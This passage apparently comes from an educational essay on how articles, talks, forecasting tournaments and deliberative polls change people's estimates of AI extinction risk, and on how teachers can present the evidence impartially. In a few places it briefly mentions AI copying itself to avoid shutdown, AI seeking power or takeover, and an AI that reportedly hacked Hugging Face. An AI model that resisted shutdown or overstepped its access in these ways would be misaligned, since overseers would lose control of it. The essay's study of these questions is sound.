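All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, whose readers thought regulation was more likely to work, but it did not differ significantly between the three. An automatic summary in the comments nevertheless states that the hopeful article created greater support. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

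Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that it also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. For example, the hopeful article described safety efforts that the fearful one left out. A student who worries less after reading it may be responding to this information rather than the tone, and a lesson that mentioned only the dangers would have misinformed her.

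### Why a rise in concern shows little about learning

Some of the earliest tests of AI risk messages had no control group. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. They then read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

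Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the articles and videos. Some people would have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. And anyone who is asked the same question just before and just after a warning about AI can guess which way the researchers expect the answer to move.

Many participants probably had no estimate to begin with, which makes their answers easy to influence. When first asked to name three events that could cause human extinction, only about 7% mentioned AI.

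The observatory also asked participants to name the three events again afterwards. It counted their awareness as increased if they moved AI up the list or added it, which 40% did on average, ranging from 26% to 64% across the surveys. It counted everyone else as showing no effect, including people who moved AI down. If a video had no effect, but 20% of viewers happened to move AI up and 20% moved it down, the observatory would still count awareness as increased in a fifth of the audience.

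The larger problem is that the observatory treated any increase as a success, whatever the participant believed at the start. A rise from 20% to 60% caused by frightening music would therefore count as a success. A viewer who dropped from 60% to 20% after learning how widely experts disagree would be counted as a failure, even though they may have learned more than anyone else.

The rise also didn't bring participants closer to expert opinion. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer was 16.2%. The participants' average started 2.7 points below that and ended 4.1 points above it. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, but participants clearly weren't far too complacent by the researchers' standards before they saw the articles and videos.

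In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven news items and 350 Americans. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Economist and CNN raised concern the most and Fox News the least, and the observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust.

But the outlets also published different content. Two of the seven items appeared in Time magazine. One, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, while the other raised it by about 4. Trust in Time can hardly explain that difference. Brodeur and colleagues kept the text almost the same, changed only the source, and found almost no effect.

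By April, the share of participants who mentioned AI when asked what could end humanity, before seeing anything, had risen from 6.9% to 12.3%. (The observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) Although ChatGPT had been in the news for months and at least 80% of participants in every survey knew of it, about seven in eight still didn't mention AI.

Asking people how much their concern has changed is also unreliable. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. People may say this because the article impressed them, or because they have forgotten how worried they were before.

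People can like a text without changing their minds. The AI experts in Field's survey generally thought well of the short readings they received, and liked an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most, but their opinions barely moved.

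## What a talk or discussion does to people's estimates

Unlike readers of an article, people who attend a talk or join a discussion can get answers to their questions. They also hear objections and replies, and they spend much longer on the subject than participants in most framing experiments do. They might therefore change their minds more, or for better reasons.

### A book event at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how one evening affected an audience's estimates of existential risk from AI. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at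 Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may better understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, attendees anonymously estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They chose from seven ranges, which ran from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

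| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

People also became more confident in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, it rose by 0.80.

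The changes in the estimates are less precise than they look. Kestin and Soares calculated the averages by replacing each range with its midpoint, so a change from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points, and one from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The median can only move by a whole range, which is why it rose from 50% to 70% when the average rose by only 6.4 points.

The choice of ranges may also have raised the answers. Five of the seven ranges lie above 20%, and the middle one, labelled "roughly a coin flip", is an obvious choice for anyone with no idea. The AI researchers' median of 5% falls on the border between the two lowest ranges. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who thinks the risk is 70% if nobody restrains the companies and 10% if somebody does, and who considers both equally likely, would put the overall risk at 40% but should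 answer 70% here. These features make it hard to compare the audience with AI researchers, but they can't explain the rise, because the question was the same both times.

The audience was also unusual in that 93% of the 89 agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. But to offset the surplus of people who raised their estimates, 23 of those 40 would have had to lower theirs, with none of the others raising theirs.

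Kestin and Soares found no significant differences between the 25 people affiliated with a university and the 64 others. A quarter of the 89 worked outside academia in non-scientific jobs, but Kestin and Soares did not analyze this group separately, so we can't tell from their results how officials or office staff react to a briefing on AI risk.

### Persuasion, learning or social pressure

Among the people who changed their estimates, 83% moved up. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely if each person's chance of moving up was 83% as it would be if the chance was 50%. Even allowing for their having taken the 83% from the data, that is strong evidence that something raised the estimates, but it doesn't show what.

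At least three things could explain the change in people's estimates. People may have learned good reasons to change them. Soares may have been a skilled enough speaker to move them towards whatever conclusion he was defending. Or they may have felt social pressure to report a higher number in a room where everyone had just heard the case for one. All three could have affected the same person.

| What a researcher could observe | If people learned | If the speaker persuaded them | If they felt social pressure | At Harvard |
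|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers move more than others | Likely | Likely | Likely, if they are less sure | Yes |
| Confidence rises | Possible | Likely | Possible | Yes |
| People can explain both sides better | Yes | Mainly the speaker's side | No | Not tested |
| A sceptical speaker lowers estimates | Only if his reasons are good | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| The change lasts when people answer alone a month later | Mostly | Perhaps | No | Not tested |

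Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as belief updating. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, though the correlation between the two changes was only 0.29, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. Many people probably did update in the sense that they changed their beliefs, but the rise in confidence is poor evidence that they did so for good reasons, because a persuasive speaker would also make people surer of his conclusion.

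The newcomers' rise in confidence may be a warning sign. Someone who learns that AI researchers' answers range from 0% to 70% has a reason to be less sure of her own. A person who was purely guessing can reasonably become more confident after hearing some arguments, but 0.80 points is a large rise for an hour spent mostly listening to one side of a dispute that specialists haven't settled.

The differences between newcomers and experts are also hard to interpret. People who had heard the arguments before had less to learn from Soares, but they had also had more time to form opinions that a speaker can't easily shift. Before the event, people's estimates weren't significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates. If the newcomers had only been catching up, they should have ended up at about the same level as everyone else instead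 of above it. Perhaps hearing the arguments raises people's estimates temporarily, and the effect had already worn off for those who had heard them earlier.

Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers seem more easily swayed than they were.

Ten self-described experts are too few to conclude much from. If they had been as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That may be true, but only two experts lowered their estimates.

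A reasonable person can change her estimate after a talk, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction in advance. Suppose an attendee starts at 50% and thinks Soares is equally likely to make a strong case, which would move her to 60%, or a weak one, which would move her to 40%. Her expected estimate after the talk is still 50%. If she expected to leave at 60% whatever he said, she should have been at 60% already. Everyone knew from the book's title what Soares would conclude, so his conclusion alone was no reason to change an estimate. His arguments were a reason to raise it only if they were better than people had expected, and a weak case from a leading pessimist would have been a reason to lower it.

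### Four months of argument

Soares answered a moderator but had no opponent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people on both sides spent months trying to change each other's minds. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

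*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the discussion materially changed the other's views in four months. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

This is surprising if both groups were looking for the truth. When two equally careful forecasters learn that they disagree, each has some reason to suspect a mistake, so their estimates should usually move closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also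 overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

That evidence fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who honestly believes that AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics also made mistakes, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, complaining that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked him to work on at least 15, but he wanted to concentrate on the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He remembered one clear success, with a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand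 causality. McCluskey referred him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem solvable, but suspected that the man had other objections they never reached.

In comments on the institute's announcement, another participant said that no comment thread had ever changed his mind and that he would have preferred calls. A third said that he often waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament shows that months of written exchanges can fail to change people's estimates, but better conversations might have had more effect.

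Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After seeing that forecasters with good records gave much lower figures, he reluctantly lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He was tempted to go lower, but the arguments behind the forecasts seemed weak to him. A student who sees only the forecasts may therefore respond quite differently from one who also reads the reasons.

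### Eight weeks in a smaller group

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project meant to remove some of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI discussed a single question for eight weeks. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters from the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the worried participants. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

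The worried group and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' small rise is doubtful because their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

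Discussion may not have caused much of this change. All six worried participants who changed their forecasts lowered them. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Like the Harvard study, the project had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the calls from that of the news.

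Misunderstanding was not the main reason the two groups still disagreed. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written. The worried participants knew, for instance, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. But people who can explain an opposing view well may still reject it, so a teacher can't measure understanding by how far a class converges.

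The groups also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

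Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises her estimate to 1% or more, because otherwise her present estimate would have to be higher. The sceptics therefore had to expect that most news would leave their estimates roughly unchanged. A crux can still matter a great deal to an individual. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%.

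The two sides also wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared most about whether researchers would find ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Theoretical arguments hadn't convinced the sceptics, but many said a demonstration would. OpenAI's AI has since hacked Hugging Face, which is closer to such a demonstration than anything the sceptics could have seen in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

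Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed when the question included disasters short of extinction. The worried group's median probability of an event that kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

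Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to general beliefs about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both observations are accurate, but neither side could show that its own was the right comparison for AI.

For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. When a respected student changes her answer, her classmates might change theirs for either reason.

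### Deliberative polls on AI

Forecasters and people who buy tickets to a debate about extinction are unlike most of the public. A deliberative poll starts with a broad sample instead. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly also draws on a cross-section of the public, but it usually meets for longer and has to agree on recommendations, so it is useful for advising a government but less suited to measuring how each member's opinions change.

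Stanford University ran a deliberative poll about chatbots with Meta on the last weekend of October 2023 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The poll had 1,545 participants in four countries, and a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the surveys.

| Share of participants, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
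| Think AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Know what data language models learn from | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |
| Have used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot | 62% → 74% | 62% → 69% | 64% → 74% | 60% → 71% |

Participants in every country became better informed and more positive about AI. It is unclear whether learning more made them more positive, because Germans learned the most about training data but became no more positive than Americans, who learned much less. Many people also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and may have liked it. In the second survey, most participants in each country still got the question about training data wrong.

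They became more positive about AI, but not in every respect. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. People can notice a new fault in a technology and still think better of it overall, so a single question about whether AI is good or bad would not show that they had noticed the fault.

To help separate the effect of the forum from other influences, Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group's ratings of each proposal from the change in participants' ratings. In Brazil, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points on a ten-point scale, relative to the control group. With about 36 proposals, chance alone would produce roughly two significant differences per country. The researchers found seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven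 in Spain, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey. Those who gave up a weekend to attend may have been more open to changing their minds. In Germany, the largest relative change was a rise of 1.01 points in support for chatbots that rely mainly on national sources. But the German participants had started 0.7 points below the control group on that proposal, so some of the rise may be a drift back towards the average. Such a drift can't explain the change in Brazil, where participants started below the control group and moved further away. The comparison covers only the proposals, so it can't show how much of the more positive view of AI was due to the forum.

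*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports on a deliberative poll in Norway, run as an experiment with a control group. Participants discussed the government's use of AI in deciding where to settle refugees, whom to place in a work programme and whom to release on parole. They became more supportive overall after learning about these cases. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban likewise describe earlier research as showing that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

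People who discussed chatbots and public services became more favourable to AI, while people who heard Soares became more afraid of it. Both groups may have learned something, since AI could be useful in a welfare office and still be dangerous once it surpasses humans. The organisers' choice of topic, speakers and materials probably has a large effect on whether people leave more hopeful or more worried. That is a reason to look closely at who is paying, even when an outside committee checks the materials, as one did for the forum about chatbots. Meta sells AI products, and Soares had a book to promote.

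More recent deliberative polls have also dealt with everyday uses of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 254 Americans discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes another, in which 550 Americans and Indians discussed wearable devices. None of these polls was about extinction, so they don't show whether a balanced discussion of it would leave the public more or less worried.

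Discussion may make people's opinions more conditional. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on 503 Americans and Indians who discussed AI agents in November 2025, with Meta, Microsoft and other companies as partners. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but were open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. A survey that offered only "support" and "oppose" as answers would not show that kind of progress.

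Even a balanced discussion involves social influence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that when people in a discussion voice support for a proposal, the group's opinion tends to shift towards it afterwards. The connection is stronger when they justify their support well, but not when their arguments are new. New arguments should have mattered more if people were mainly learning new information, and the quality of the reasons should not have mattered if they were only following the majority. People may be doing some of both, although a group that voices a lot of support might have shifted that way anyway.

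A later follow-up could help distinguish group pressure from other reasons people change their estimates, because people should feel less pressure from a group they left long ago. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin followed up with participants a year after a political deliberation to see whether it had influenced how they voted. Kestin and Soares asked both sets of questions on the same evening, and they can't easily find the same 89 people again because they collected no names.

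## How to write and test materials that inform without persuading

People who organise a lesson or a public discussion about AI risk have to choose speakers and reading without aiming for a particular answer. This is hard because people who know a subject well often assume that anyone who understood it would agree with them.

In the 1970s, companies promoting nuclear power and genetic engineering sought help from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues. In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), he recalls that the companies believed people considered their technologies too risky only because they didn't understand them. But someone can understand a nuclear reactor and still not want one nearby. A teacher who expects every student who understands AI to end up frightened, or reassured, makes the same mistake. According to *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In* (2026),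 many practitioners still see risk communication as a way to correct or persuade the public, although researchers recommend dialogue.

Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) that experts should tell decision-makers candidly what they do and don't know. To choose the right facts, a writer has to find out what readers want, what options they have, and how likely they think each option is to work. A student choosing a career needs to know how soon AI might do particular jobs, while a voter considering a pause in AI development needs to know what the pause might prevent and what it would delay.

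### Five rules for informing

In 2020, Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for communicating evidence:

- Inform the reader's decision instead of pushing her towards an option.
- Give both benefits and harms, but make clear how much evidence supports each claim.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State how good the evidence is.
- Correct common misconceptions before readers encounter them.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the five rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). In the first experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, from the National Health Service, described the vaccines as "safe and effective". The balanced text included trial results, the frequency of side effects, and a statement that nobody knew how long immunity would last. In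 the second experiment, 1,034 people read either the government's case for a new nuclear power station or a balanced version.

| Average trust, 1 to 7 | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Information about vaccines | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Producers of the vaccine text | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Information about nuclear power | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Producers of the nuclear text | 4.35 | 4.63 |

Only the differences for nuclear power were statistically significant. In both experiments, people who began with doubts about the technology trusted the balanced text more. The 14% most favourable to vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

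Compared with readers of the balanced text, readers of the persuasive nuclear text trusted what they read less but supported the power station more. Kerr and colleagues hadn't asked participants about the power station beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. A writer who follows the rules may therefore get less agreement, and an organisation that wants agreement will be tempted to break the rules.

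Material can persuade without stating anything false. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2024) describes texts that look like neutral information but select their facts to produce a particular belief or action. For example, a leaflet might report that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% but carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is absolute, so the benefit may look larger than it is. AI forecasts can be presented just as selectively. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times that of superforecasters, but the two medians were less than three percentage points apart. A campaigner could report the ratio to make the disagreement look large, or the difference to make it look small.

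### The case against openness

Some philosophers doubt that experts should always be so open. John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018) explains the reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*. A layperson who accepts a scientific claim assumes both that she should believe claims that meet scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' claims to meet them. Most people who distrust science doubt the second assumption, and they often judge it by an idealised picture of how scientists behave.

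In 2009, someone published a collection of climate scientists' emails, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some data. Closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but many laypeople thought they had caught the scientists cheating. John concludes that scientists may "well-lead" people, that is, lead them to sound beliefs even if that involves hiding complications.

Moore replies that well-leading fails if the audience finds out, and that it assumes an audience that already trusts the experts. He adds that outsiders' scrutiny can improve science, as when AIDS activists challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, which he calls epistemic paternalism. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* that the public is owed openness, whether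 or not it makes people more compliant.

Even if well-leading, or slanting an account to lead people to a sound belief, is justified in communicating climate science, it can't justify slanting an account of AI extinction forecasts. It requires knowing which belief is sound, and experts disagree about that. Their disagreement is also one of the most important facts a student can learn.

John's worry does show that a lesson on AI risk needs to show students how forecasters produce and revise their numbers. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about bad news lowers trust because people imagine that science is infallible, and proposes better science education as the remedy.

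### Selection, false balance and warnings

Brown accepts that writers must leave things out, but thinks they should choose what readers would find relevant given the readers' own values. A writer can check this by imagining that a fact she cut had supported the opposite conclusion. If she would then have kept it, she is choosing facts for the conclusion they support, which is persuading rather than informing.

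Writers can drift into persuasion without planning to. *Negotiating Tensions Between Theory and Design in the Development of Mailings* describes a team designing material for people recovering from heart trouble. Early drafts showed taking medicine and not taking it as two similar paths. After trying prototypes on users, the team drew taking medicine as a solid line with a tick and not taking it as a dotted detour. That may be right for patients when one choice is medically better. A teacher who keeps revising a text because students don't seem worried enough will drift in the same way, but without that justification. Setting goals at the start, which *Assessing the Outputs, Outcomes, and Impacts of Science Communication* describes as a basic condition for evaluating a project, would also make such drift easier to notice.

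A text can give each side's reasons similar space and state separately how common each view is. A lesson that only gives Yampolskiy and LeCun equal time creates false balance, as critics of neutrality charge. Reporting only how many people hold each view would be no better, because students can't judge how good the reasons for a view are from its popularity.

Materials should also avoid exaggerating uncertainty. *Fostering trustworthy information* states that magnifying uncertainty for strategic reasons is as irresponsible as hiding it. "Nobody knows" can be an honest answer about extinction, but it doesn't justify ignoring what researchers have established about current AI systems.

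The most serious objection is that a grave danger calls for a warning rather than a balanced account of both sides. Brown allows that persuasion may be justified in emergencies, especially when a bad decision would harm other people, and human extinction would harm everyone.

Everyone can see that a fire is an emergency, but experts disagree about whether AI is one, so a teacher who invokes the emergency exception has already taken a side. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European report, discusses the argument that false alarms and too much information can make people stop listening when the science is very uncertain. A one-sided message can also put off the people it is most important to reach. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that about a third of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians'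 communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, and most of that third thought key information had been missing. People may not know what made them sceptical, but it is not obvious that leaving out the uncertainties would have helped.

A warning can also be informative. A 5% chance of extinction is alarming even without dramatic presentation, and readers who know where the number comes from can decide how alarmed to be. Campaigners are free to go further and try to persuade if they do so openly, because their audience can allow for it. Students can't allow for it as easily when the person trying to persuade them also grades their essays.

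### When a teacher should take a side

The philosopher Michael Hand argued in 2008 that teachers should use what he calls the epistemic criterion to decide when to stay neutral. As Warnick and Smith summarise it, a matter is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without being contrary to reason. Teachers should stay neutral on controversial matters and endorse the correct view on the rest. Disagreement alone doesn't make a matter controversial, or teachers would have to stay neutral about whether the Holocaust happened.

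By this criterion, a teacher can state as fact that the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but she should stay neutral about whether 5% is a good estimate. She can also correct a student who thinks companies control exactly what their AI does.

Warnick and Smith object that controversy has more than one dimension. For example, the answer to "Should governments slow down AI?" depends on how likely a catastrophe is, whether a slowdown would work, and how much present benefit people would give up to avoid a catastrophe. A teacher can split the question into these parts and treat each differently. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) rejects two of Hand's main arguments but keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions. The claim that AI will end humanity seems to be one. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited*, an essay on the objections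 to his article.

The criterion is hard to apply at the extremes. Some researchers would call Yampolskiy's 99.9% contrary to reason, and others would say the same of LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. A teacher who isn't an expert has no good way to rule out either, so she should explain the reasoning behind both estimates and tell the class how unusual the estimates are.

The British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse's Humanities Curriculum Project, which began in 1967, served students aged 14 to 16. Teachers acted as neutral chairmen when the class discussed controversial questions of value. In *Teaching About Race Relations*, Bagley describes an evaluation of materials on race developed from the project. Students whose specially trained teachers acted as neutral chairmen became moderately more tolerant on average.

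So students' opinions can change even under a neutral chairman. The materials may have steered the students, or the students may have learned that some of their prejudices were false, and we can't tell which from the teacher's silence. The EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, distinguishes neutrality, which is a personal stance, from impartiality, which is a way of teaching. A teacher can steer a class by what she emphasises without ever revealing her opinion, and she can also reveal it and still treat opposing views fairly. If students ask for her own p(doom), she could wait to answer until they have written down theirs, and then explain what would change her mind.

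Critics of neutrality also ask whose opinions a class normally hears. In *Shifting Out of “Neutral”*, Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001) interviewed beginning teachers committed to social justice. They prefer that teachers highlight the perspectives of subordinated groups. In a lesson on AI, students could hear from someone refused a loan by a biased system as well as from company leaders and famous scientists. They would hear a view they might otherwise miss, but they wouldn't learn from it how likely extinction is.

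### Judging the arguments or the experts

Students can't check most technical claims about AI, and markers of expertise that could help them judge the experts instead are much less useful for AI forecasts than for settled questions. Levy and Savulescu (2020) list five such markers in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*. They think laypeople should defer to experts on settled questions, such as whether vaccines work.

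| Marker of expertise | Use in judging AI extinction forecasts |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Turing Award winners disagree with each other |
| Track record | Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk |
| Intellectual honesty | Students can check whether a forecaster declares funding and admits mistakes |
| Ability to answer objections | Students can compare the two sides' replies to each other |
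| Consensus | None on the probability |

Levy and Savulescu argue that a consensus deserves deference because many people with different kinds of expertise have tried to find fault with it. When there is no consensus yet, as in the first months of COVID-19, they want people from other fields, such as philosophers and lawyers, to help test the claims. A school class has less to contribute than these professionals, but it can do some of the same testing.

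A student can notice that two forecasts cover different events or dates without knowing how a neural network learns. She can also find the step in the arguments where two experts start to disagree. If one expects AI to improve gradually and the other expects a sudden jump, she knows which evidence to look for, even if she can't yet tell who is right.

For claims about what current AI systems can do, a non-specialist should mostly rely on people who test them, though she usually won't read their work herself. Moore points out that laypeople rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on "trust proxies", such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a randomly selected group of citizens who have studied the matter. A teacher, who is also a trust proxy, can teach students how to choose good ones.

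Students also need to distinguish doubts about the evidence from doubts about the people presenting it. Covitt and Anderson (2022) make this distinction in *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science*, separating the limits of scientists' evidence from deception and bias among scientists. They note that textbooks contain mostly settled science, without the doubts found in journal articles, so students may think that science is certain. A class could list its doubts about a forecast and sort them into the two kinds. "Nobody has seen an AI like this" is a doubt about the evidence, and "he owns shares in the company" is a doubt about the forecaster. More research could reduce the first kind of doubt, but the second is a reason to consult a different source.

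### One forecast written three ways

A newspaper could truthfully print either "AI experts warn that the technology could wipe out humanity" or "Most AI researchers think AI probably won't wipe out humanity." Neither statement gives a probability, so readers have to guess it from the tone.

Readers who know that experts are concerned, but not what probability the experts give, may guess it badly. In October 2005, when bird flu threatened to become a pandemic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked two groups how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts answered about 10%. Technology experts, whom Fischhoff calls as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, gave higher probabilities. He thinks they had probably seen the health experts' concern and assumed that the danger must be likely. But the health experts also expected the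 virus to kill about 15% of those infected, so a 10% chance was reason enough for concern.

Giving a single number helps, but the sentence "AI researchers put the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at 5%" leaves out the many researchers who gave other answers. It also misdescribes the question, which included outcomes in which people survive without control of their future.

A fuller version for a class of 16-year-olds could read:

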